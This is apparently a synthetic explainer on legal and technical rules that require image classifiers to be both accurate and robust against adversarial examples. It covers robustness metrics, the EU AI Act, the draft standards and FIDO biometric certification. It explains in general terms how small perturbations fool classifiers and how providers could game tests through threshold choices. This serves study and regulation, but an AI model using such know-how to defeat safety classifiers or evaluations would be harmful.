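# Requiring both accuracy and adversarial robustness from classifiers

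## Accuracy, adversarial robustness and a rule that requires both

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most modern ones are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and the good ones label nearly all ordinary pictures correctly. But an attacker can often make even a good classifier change its label by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. A law or technical standard can therefore set a joint requirement, under which a system must label enough ordinary inputs correctly and must still label enough of them correctly when an attacker alters them.

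Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then raised or lowered every colour value in the picture by 0.007, choosing whichever direction would make the network's answer worse. That is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

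Their explanation starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes of 0.007 shift the sum by about 1,054 times the average weight, although no single value has visibly changed. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The attack works on most pictures. One type of network misclassified under 1% of unaltered handwritten digits, but 89.4% after a coarser version of the attack that left the digits readable to people.

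### The two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. For a classifier f and n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 if not.

Robustness can be measured only against a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. Goals matter because some errors may be harmless. The maker of a malware filter, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. They advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender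 may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

An attacker's capabilities are usually described by a limit on how far they may change the input, called the perturbation budget, ε. An adversarial perturbation is a change within this budget that the attacker chooses to cause a wrong label. A norm measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

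A rule that sets the attacker's budget ε must also name the norm, because ε alone doesn't determine which changes are allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses two budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. With colour values running from 0 to 1, it uses budgets of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps. Under the ℓ2 budget, the attacker may change every value by about 2.3 steps, or change a single value by half its range. Each budget therefore allows some changes that the other forbids.

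Both budgets are crude models of real attackers, who might rotate an image or shift its colours instead. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation δ within the budget:

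$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\right].$$

Robust accuracy requires answers to be correct as well as stable. A classifier that labels every picture a panda never changes its answer, but on ten equally common categories its robust accuracy is 10%.

### Measured and certified robust accuracy

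For most networks, nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly. There are far too many permitted changes to try, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case) even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore compute upper or lower bounds instead.

Attacking a classifier gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy on the tested inputs. The measurement replaces "every δ" in the formula with "every δ that the attacks tried". Because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation, the result can overstate robust accuracy on those inputs but cannot understate it. How much it overstates depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 categories, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. One classifier labelled 69.6% of the unaltered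 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.4% under projected gradient descent, which repeats the panda step many times in smaller steps while staying within the budget, and to 42.4% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A second classifier scored 46.0% and 43.1% under the same attacks. Both classifiers would therefore meet a robustness minimum of 45% under projected gradient descent and fail it under AutoAttack. The first classifier is more robust by the first test, and the second is more robust by the other.

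From below, testers prove. Certified accuracy counts an input only if the classifier labels it correctly and a proof rules out every harmful perturbation within the budget:

$$\text{certified accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{ and a proof covers }x_i\right].$$

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a simple proof of this kind. The network gives each category a score, and its design guarantees that the list of scores never moves farther in ℓ2 distance than the input does. If the correct category leads every other by more than √2·ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the label. The factor is √2 because one perturbation can both lower the leader's score and raise a rival's. Some inputs with smaller leads are also robust, so certified accuracy can be lower than robust accuracy on the inputs tested, but never higher.

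On the same test inputs the four numbers always fall in one order:

$$\text{certified}\ \le\ \text{robust}\ \le\ \text{measured}\ \le\ \text{clean}.$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because the attacker is allowed to leave a picture unchanged, so any picture the classifier already gets wrong counts against both. Measured accuracy obeys the same limit as long as the tester counts those pictures as failures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) expresses the robust error as the ordinary error plus a "boundary error", the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget ε of a point where its label flips. This share is the difference between clean and robust accuracy. It is zero when ε is zero, never shrinks as ε increases, and can grow steeply. For a small network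 on CIFAR-10, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports accuracy of 92.1% with no perturbation, 80.4% at a budget of 2/255, 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255.

If the accuracy minimum is no higher than the robustness minimum, any system that meets the robustness minimum also meets the accuracy minimum. The accuracy minimum therefore adds a requirement only when it is the higher of the two.

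Requiring both often matters because of how developers make classifiers robust. The most common method is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs perturbed to be as hard as possible for its current version. This usually lowers clean accuracy compared with a standard model, one trained without any such defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found an average loss in all four groups of robust classifiers it compared, 186 classifiers in total.

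### A model clause

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a robustness assessment must specify the thing under test, the expected behaviour with a criterion for acceptance, and the condition under which the tester checks it. Legislation can be much looser. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds its robustness provisions insufficiently specified. A joint requirement that a tester could apply might read as follows, with numbers that are only examples.

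> The maker submits one version of the system and freezes its weights, software and settings before testing. The tester draws inputs that the maker has not seen, at random, from the photographs that the system will receive in its stated use. To pass, the system must label at least 90% of inputs from this distribution correctly, and at least 60% correctly under every change that moves no colour value by more than 8/255 (ℓ∞ norm). The attacker knows the whole system, including its weights and settings. The tester must establish both minimums together at a confidence level of 95%. A refusal to answer counts as an error.

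Point 1 stops a maker from submitting a standard model for the accuracy test and an adversarially trained one for the robustness test, then selling either. A maker could also do this more subtly by using one network with different settings for each test, such as the threshold above which it rejects an input as suspicious. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more innocent inputs, which is why Carlini and colleagues want developers of such defences to show how clean accuracy falls as the threshold changes. If the threshold is frozen and refusals count as errors, rejecting innocent inputs lowers the model's score on the accuracy test.

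The rule includes a confidence level because a system can do better on a sample by luck than it would overall. Point 4 is difficult to verify for a different reason: it covers every change, so an attack can disprove it but failed attacks can't prove it. A regulator who accepts attack results as sufficient should say so and name the attacks, for instance by requiring 60% measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack. That rule is weaker, but testers can apply it to many classifiers for which nobody has a useful proof.

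Leaving sampling error aside, even the weaker rule separates good models in an early version of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10. The top entry had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a measured robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the second had 91.10% and 65.87%, so both pass. The third, with 88.50% and 64.58%, exceeds the robustness threshold by more than four points but fails on accuracy.

### Two minimums or one average

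Researchers who compare defences often combine the two accuracies into a single score. This is convenient for ranking, but a legal test based on that score would admit different systems than a rule that requires both minimums. Four invented models illustrate this with the minimums above, 90% and 60%.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Under the clause |
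|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 62 | 76.5 | 73.8 | passes |
| B | 96 | 40 | 68.0 | 56.5 | fails on robustness |
| C | 84 | 66 | 75.0 | 73.9 | fails on accuracy |
| D | 97 | 58 | 77.5 | 72.6 | fails on robustness |

Only A meets both minimums, although D has the highest average. The two minimums average 75, and a rule that required only an average of 75 would admit A, C and D. An average lets each extra point of clean accuracy make up for a missing point of robust accuracy, which isn't possible when each has its own minimum.

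Changing the weights does little to help. A comes first only if clean accuracy gets a weight between about 0.36 and 0.40, and a regulator would have to know the candidates beforehand to choose a weight in that range. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also ranks defences by the harmonic mean, twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum, which penalises a large gap between them. Here it moves D down to third place but puts C first, and C fails on accuracy.

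Averaging clean and robust accuracy can rank an undefended model above a defended one. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) scores classifiers by an equally weighted average of the two. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a standard model with 62.09% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack averages 31.05%. The same type of network, trained with a well-known defence, has 43.81% and 12.82% and averages 28.32%. Any robustness minimum above zero would have excluded the standard model.

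The average can still be defended. If a known share p of inputs comes from attackers who always find a harmful perturbation when one exists, the expected share of correct labels is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy. With p at 1%, model D would label 96.6% of inputs correctly and model A only 90.7%, so it would be odd to ban D. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. But p depends on the attackers, who presumably attack more often when attacks work, and the errors they aim for may do more harm than random ones. A weighted average is therefore reasonable if a regulator can estimate both the frequency and the harm of attacks, and two minimums are better otherwise. Bunzel keeps the two accuracies apart for a similar reason, calling the trade-off "inherently two-dimensional".

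### Other forms of the rule

A joint requirement can take forms other than a single pair of numbers. A tiered rule sets several pairs, say 85% accuracy and 40% robustness for a basic level and 90% and 60% for a higher one, and ties each level to a use or a label. Another kind of rule limits the accuracy gap, which is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a reference standard model, in percentage points. Its effect depends heavily on which reference the regulator picks. A third kind starts from values that the maker declares. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sets the required robustness level at a fixed floor or the maker's declared level minus a permitted drop, whichever is higher. With a floor of 55% and a permitted drop of 5 points, a maker who declares 70% has to reach 65%.

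## The EU AI Act: both required, no numbers set

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every high-risk AI system to be both accurate and resistant to attack, but sets no minimum number for either. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and safety components in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. These requirements would not apply to an app that identifies garden birds.

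### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers three properties of high-risk systems: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Each must reach "an appropriate level", and the system's performance on all three must stay consistent for its whole lifecycle. The provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system and puts it on the market, must ensure this. Because the text joins the three properties with "and", a provider can't offer excellent accuracy in place of cybersecurity. The Act doesn't define the appropriate level, or how much performance may vary and still count as consistent.

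The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but sets no deadline. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a study of the accuracy requirement, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) write that it remains uncertain whether anyone is developing these benchmarks.

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but the article mentions metrics only for accuracy.

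The fourth paragraph deals with accidents. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers may use backup systems and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs distort what it learns next.

The fifth paragraph requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

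This duty is broader than robust accuracy. A provider could meet it by keeping a fairly weak classifier and adding a detector that sends suspicious images to a human. The model clause in the previous section counts every refusal as an error, so such a system might fail that clause and still satisfy Article 15.

### Attacks fall under cybersecurity

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) show in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that resistance to adversarial examples, which engineers call "adversarial robustness", falls under the Act's cybersecurity paragraph rather than its robustness paragraph. In their reading, paragraph 4 (robustness) covers unintended causes of error, such as noisy data or a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, while paragraph 5 (cybersecurity) covers deliberate ones.

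The drafting history supports this reading. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, on which the Act builds, put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27, part of the non-binding preamble, still describes resistance to manipulation as technical robustness. The reading is also in some tension with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity covers accidents as well as attacks. But it seems secure, because paragraph 5 explicitly names adversarial examples.

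Because the Act classifies resistance to adversarial attacks as cybersecurity, a benchmark for it would have to come under "any other relevant performance metrics". The paragraph on benchmarks requires the Commission to encourage them for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers can also show compliance with paragraph 5 through a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act, as far as it covers the same requirements. A provider could then prove accuracy and resistance to attack in separate procedures.

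### Can a provider trade one for the other?

The Act allows for conflicts between its requirements but has no formula for resolving them. Article 8(1) requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, calls for "an appropriate balance" among the measures that fulfil the requirements, and it permits some remaining risk if that risk is acceptable. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to record any trade-offs in the choice of technical solutions.

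A provider may therefore give up some accuracy for robustness, or the reverse, as long as each property still reaches an appropriate level, the remaining risk is acceptable, and the provider writes down the reasons. Of the invented models in the previous section, a provider could probably defend model A, with 91% clean accuracy and 62% robust accuracy, or model D, with 97% and 58%. Model B, with 96% and 40%, would be harder to defend if D were available, because D is better on both measures. A standard model with almost no robust accuracy would be hardest to defend wherever attacks are likely, unless other parts of the system stopped them.

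The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read "appropriate" robustness as "as resilient as possible", but add that providers must balance robustness against the other requirements. On that reading, providers need not sacrifice accuracy for every possible gain in resilience, as the phrase taken literally would require. For attacks, Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over their own errors. The Act's wording on accuracy is about as weak as its wording on attacks, so neither accuracy nor resilience to attacks has clear priority.

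Researchers also disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Nolte and colleagues cite work on both sides without settling the question. Given that disagreement, an authority could ask a provider whether a loss of accuracy was necessary.

"State of the art" is harder to apply, because the most accurate classifiers are usually not the most robust ones. If a regulator compared each property with the best available, a system would have to match the best standard model on clean accuracy and the best robust model under attack. Often no existing system could do both, because robust models usually lose some clean accuracy.

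Comparing whole systems makes more sense. On this reading, a provider falls short of the state of the art if an established method would improve one property without worsening the other. This fits Article 9's call for balance and the view of Nolte and colleagues that providers should regularly review the required level of robustness in light of the state of the art and the other requirements. It is still an interpretation, since Article 8 doesn't specify which model to compare with. The words "generally acknowledged" also suggest that a provider need not match the latest record on a public ranking.

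### Who picks the metric and the threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare, and if 2 people in 1,000 had it, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be right 99.8% of the time but miss every case. They use melanoma detection to illustrate four choices that decide whether a system counts as accurate enough.

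A provider first chooses a metric. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, so it penalises only misses, while precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be melanoma, so it penalises only false alarms. The Act allows any of these, so clean accuracy is just one option. In its request for European standards, the Commission explained that "accuracy" means how well a system performs its intended task and warned against confusing it with the statistical measure.

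A provider with several metrics must decide how to balance them. It can combine precision and recall into a single score, which hides the kind of error the system makes, or set a separate threshold for each.

The third decision is choosing the test data. A test set can match the population by sex, age and ethnicity separately and still contain very few older black women, so testing on it would reveal little about how well the system works for them. Photographs from different devices cause a similar problem. When there are several pictures of one patient, splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of how the system will do on new patients but makes it harder to balance the pictures.

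The last choice is the threshold for acceptance, which can depend on how the system is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the system should outperform dermatologists if it replaces yearly check-ups by a dermatologist. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough.

The provider makes all four choices. Annex IV requires the provider to list and justify its metrics, and to report the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. But neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe the metric for a given use or the form of the justification.

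The choice of metric also affects how robust a classifier appears under attack. Suppose a test set has 1,000 skin lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. A detector finds 18 of the melanomas and clears 970 of the 980 harmless lesions, for a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Now suppose an attacker can make every melanoma look harmless to the detector but cannot cause any new false alarms. Robust accuracy is only 1.8 points lower, at 97.0%, but recall falls from 90% to zero. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some accuracy metrics than under others, and they propose "robustness hacking" as a subject for research.

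### Who picks the perturbation budget

Unlike an accuracy test, a robustness test requires a decision about how far the attacker may change the input (the perturbation budget). The Act mentions adversarial examples but doesn't specify a budget, a norm for measuring it, or what the attacker is assumed to know. It requires only that technical solutions suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". The provider assesses those as part of its own risk management, so by default it chooses the budget.

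That gives it a lot of influence over the result. With the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier, a provider that promised 60% robust accuracy would meet that figure at a budget of 4/255 but not at 8/255. A declared robustness level therefore means little unless the provider also states the budget and the norm.

There are good reasons not to fix one budget for every system. If a hospital camera sends its pictures straight to the melanoma detector, an attacker must break into the hospital's network to change individual pixels, whereas anyone can edit a photograph before uploading it to an app. Attackers might also alter the skin or the lighting, which a pixel budget describes badly. The provider understands these circumstances best, but it also gains the most from assuming a weak attacker.

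### Separate drafts for accuracy, robustness and attacks

EU product laws usually state the required result and leave technical details to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that anyone who follows it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Following the standards is voluntary. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act.

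The drafters first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single draft European standard, prEN 18229-2. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, describes the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, guidance and high-level requirements, with a method for adapting them to particular uses. The Serbian comment period closed on 6 January 2026.

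Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July, lists prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" instead of its old title, "Accuracy and robustness". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for it, still has the old title, but the abstract is about transparency. DIN has since opened separate projects for DIN's Part 4, on accuracy, and DIN's Part 5, on robustness, both of which began on 4 August 2026.

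Part 4 will probably contain no accuracy threshold for melanoma detectors or any other product. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, it offers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected no such thresholds in the earlier joint draft either. They write that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

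A third document, prEN 18282, covers adversarial attacks. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5) and covers only cybersecurity problems specific to AI. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page, the draft entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment, on 7 May 2026 and is not yet harmonised.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but does not quantify "small". Its table of contents lists clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for different products. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria"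 for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the introduction allows providers to use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the documentation. It also states that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

The joint requirement is thus spread over at least three drafts from two working groups. The group for foundational and societal aspects handles the parts on accuracy and robustness, while a cybersecurity group wrote prEN 18282. Specialists in attacks may well write better attack tests, but a provider could follow each document correctly and still use different settings for the accuracy and attack tests, unless one of the drafts ruled this out as the model clause does.

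CEN-CENELEC intends prEN 18282 to be used with the other harmonised standards and leaves overall risk management to a separate process. That process would presumably cover the balance between accuracy and robustness. Nolte and colleagues expect standards to offer guidance on processes and metrics but not to prescribe a ratio such as 40 to 60.

### What Spain advises in the meantime

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published non-binding guides for providers who can't wait for the standards. Like the drafts, they split the subject, with one guide each for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

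The robustness guide by AESIA (2025) tells providers to set minimum robustness levels suited to the task in advance, and to keep the system above them. The provider first decides how robust the system needs to be and chooses metrics to match. It then plans and runs experiments, compares the results with its own targets, and improves the system or the test if they fall short. In one example, about software that recommends employees for promotion, the design team sets the thresholds.

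If requirements conflict, the provider must document the conflict and explain its preferences. If a system later falls below its documented level and the provider can't repair it, the provider must correct the documentation and notify the organisations that use the system. These procedures are sensible, but they let the provider set every number.

Another example concerns software that detects false complaints. The tester picks equal numbers of true and false complaints, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and studies how sensitive the system is to the changes. The 5% is effectively a perturbation budget. But an attacker would choose the words that do the most damage, so a system could pass this test and still fail against a deliberate attack. AESIA treats protection against adversarial attacks mainly as a matter for cybersecurity, in line with the Act's division. The guide also names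 prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but the renumbering has made that reference out of date.

### Dates, assessors and fines

An amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives providers more time to comply with the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as CV sorting, the duties apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, they apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. A melanoma detector that counts as a medical device would be in this second group. Raposo considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they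 mostly delay those demands.

In most cases the provider assesses its own system and keeps the technical documentation as evidence. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect melanoma detectors to need one because of the EU's medical device rules.

After a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities check compliance. They may fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk requirements. Because the Act sets no minimum level of accuracy or resilience, an authority has to show that a system's level was not appropriate, based on the intended purpose, the state of the art and the provider's own records. A provider that chose weak targets but documented them carefully could be difficult to fine.

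### Whether the law should contain numbers

*Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Carovano and Meinke, 2021), written while the Act was still a draft, called for a specialised AI institute to settle such trade-offs. It likened the draft to a "blank cheque" and objected that it left value judgements to standards bodies without democratic representation. The proposed institute could set binding metrics and thresholds for a particular use of AI, with the European Parliament's approval. Carovano and Meinke later suggested giving these powers to the EU's AI Office, which was added during the negotiations, instead of creating a new organisation.

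They also proposed a rule that a computer could check. Once the institute had chosen the metrics and the attacks, developers could sell only models on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. To illustrate the rule, they trained models to predict job applicants' success from photographs of their faces and plotted each model's error against its susceptibility to adversarial examples.

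This rule would exclude only models that are clearly inferior to another. Among the four invented models from the previous section, it would exclude B, because D is both more accurate and more robust, and allow A, C and D. It would also allow a standard model with the highest clean accuracy, even if its robust accuracy were zero, because no other model matches its clean accuracy.

Carovano and Meinke therefore add thresholds or, where the institute sets none, a "reasonability principle". It bars a developer from choosing a highly accurate but very insecure model, or a very secure but highly inaccurate one, and requires the developer to explain why it rejected the other models on the frontier. Applying the principle again requires human judgement, so the computable part of the proposal can't settle the trade-off alone.

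The frontier is also uncertain. A developer can compare only the models it knows about, and a developer that trains few models can easily put one of them on the frontier. The frontier depends on the attacks used in testing, too. In the ImageNet example above, two classifiers swapped ranks when the tester switched from projected gradient descent to AutoAttack. A regulator would have to specify the attacks before anyone could determine whether a classifier met the rule, and perhaps revise the specification whenever someone found a better attack.

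Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the Act should not set numbers because high-risk systems do such different work that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". A minimum strict enough for software that replaces a dermatologist might ban a useful tool that helps decide which patients a dermatologist should see first. Open wording also keeps the law applicable as technology changes. A further reason not to set a number for robustness is that better attacks can lower the measured robust accuracy of a model that hasn't changed.

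These arguments are strong against putting one pair of numbers into Article 15, but much weaker against setting numbers for a single narrow use, where the task, the likely attackers and the consequences of each error are better known. FIDO's certification scheme for biometric systems sets numerical limits on both ordinary errors and successful attacks.

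## FIDO biometric certification: numbers set for both

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face runs a classifier with two outputs, accept and reject. The phone stores a reference when the owner enrols, scores how closely each new face resembles that reference, and accepts if the score is above a threshold. Because a photograph of the owner also resembles the owner, many systems add a second check for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. Fingerprint readers work in much the same way.

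Companies can have such systems certified under the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (version 4.1, January 2025) of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways to sign in without passwords. Laboratories accredited by the alliance test the systems. The requirements limit three error rates. The false reject rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that the system rejects. The false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people, using their own face or finger, that the system accepts. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attempts using an imitation of the owner's face or finger, such as a printed photograph or a gelatin finger, that the system accepts.

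The first two rates together correspond to clean accuracy, and the third corresponds to measured robust accuracy. Setting separate limits for the first two lets FIDO treat accepting a stranger as far worse than making an owner try again. At its strictest level, the maximum false reject rate is 500 times the maximum false accept rate.

A limit on successful attacks is useful only alongside a limit on false rejects. A system that rejects everybody never accepts a stranger or a fake, so it would pass any test that measured only security.

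### The levels

FIDO runs two biometric certification programmes. One uses BioLevels to certify sensors and software built into a device. The other uses face verification levels to certify services that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, for example when someone opens a bank account from home.

| Certificate | People in accuracy test | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted attacks |
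|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per type |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per type |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per type |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per type |
| Face verification 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per type, 4% overall |
| Face verification 2, photographed document | 100 | 0.033% | 7% | 7% per type, 4% overall |
| Face verification 2, image read electronically | 100 | 0.033% | 5% | 7% per type, 4% overall |

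A BioLevel's digit sets its attack limit, and the presence or absence of a plus sign sets its accuracy limits. BioLevel 1+ is therefore stricter than BioLevel 2 on ordinary errors but more lenient on attacks. At levels without a plus, the vendor must also submit test data showing at most 1 false accept in 10,000 and at most 5% false rejects, and the laboratory checks that its own results are consistent with the vendor's data.

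The false accept limits above come from the document's table of criteria, but section 3.4.3.1 gives different ones: 1 in 100 for BioLevels 1 and 1+, and 1 in 10,000 for BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table is almost certainly right, because the section on statistics uses the same figures and a BioLevel 2 test is too small to verify a limit of 1 in 10,000. The test has 25 people, who form only 300 pairs. Even if the system confused none of them, the laboratory could show with 80% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.54%, which is 54 times that limit. The discrepancy would matter in a law, since a BioLevel 1+ product with a false accept rate of 0.5% would pass under section 3.4.3.1 and fail under the table.

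The limits on false rejects and accepted attacks have changed over time. A 2017 draft capped false rejects at 3%, and a 2018 draft capped accepted attacks at 20% for most attack types and 50% for the rest. In 2020, version 2.0 cut the attack limit to 7% and set the false-reject limit at 5%. The revision history gives no reason for loosening one limit while tightening the other, but one would expect this if catching more fakes meant rejecting more legitimate users.

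### One operating point for all three rates

The vendor chooses the threshold but must keep it the same for all the tests. FIDO requires the laboratory to measure false accepts and false rejects at that threshold, which must correspond to the false accept rate the vendor claims. The threshold for the attack test must correspond to the same claim.

Suppose a face-unlock product has three possible settings and would get the following results with each. The numbers are invented, and the first two columns include the allowance for chance described below.

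| Setting | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted attacks, worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.008% | 3.1% | 18 of 150 (12.0%) |
| Medium | 0.005% | 5.8% | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| Strict | 0.002% | 8.4% | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |

The vendor wants BioLevel 2+. At the loose setting, the product accepts too many attacks. The medium setting brings accepted attacks under 7% but pushes false rejects over 5%, and the strict setting raises them further. No setting earns BioLevel 2+, although the loose one would earn BioLevel 1+. If the vendor could choose a different setting for each test, it would pass both by reporting 3.1% false rejects from the loose setting and 2.7% accepted attacks from the strict one.

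A regulator can require a single operating point without knowing the right trade-off or picking a threshold, and even a law without numbers, like the EU AI Act, could include this requirement. FIDO's rules also cover products that change their own settings. If a product uses one threshold in quiet surroundings and another in noisy ones, the laboratory tests each configuration. The vendor's own test data must come from the same system at the same operating point.

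If the camera never gets a usable picture, the laboratory counts a false reject for a genuine user and a failed attack for a fake. A vendor can therefore block fakes by rejecting poor pictures, but blocking genuine users in the same way raises its false reject rate.

When the system can't enrol someone after three tries, the laboratory recruits another person instead. The laboratory must report how often this happens, but no certification level limits it. A fingerprint reader could therefore lower its false reject rate by failing to enrol people with worn fingertips.

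### How the laboratory tests

Each person in the accuracy test makes ten tries, with changes in lighting, pose and expression if the system recognises faces. For 245 people that gives 2,450 tries. The laboratory then uses software to compare recordings of each person's tries with everyone else's references, so it can measure false accepts without further visits.

A system passes only if the upper bound on its error rate, not just the observed rate, is below the limit. To find this bound, the laboratory draws a new group at random from the people it tested, allowing repeats, then draws from those people's attempts and calculates the error rate. It does this at least 1,000 times and takes the value that 80% of the results fall below. It draws people first because a system that fails to recognise someone once will probably fail to recognise them again.

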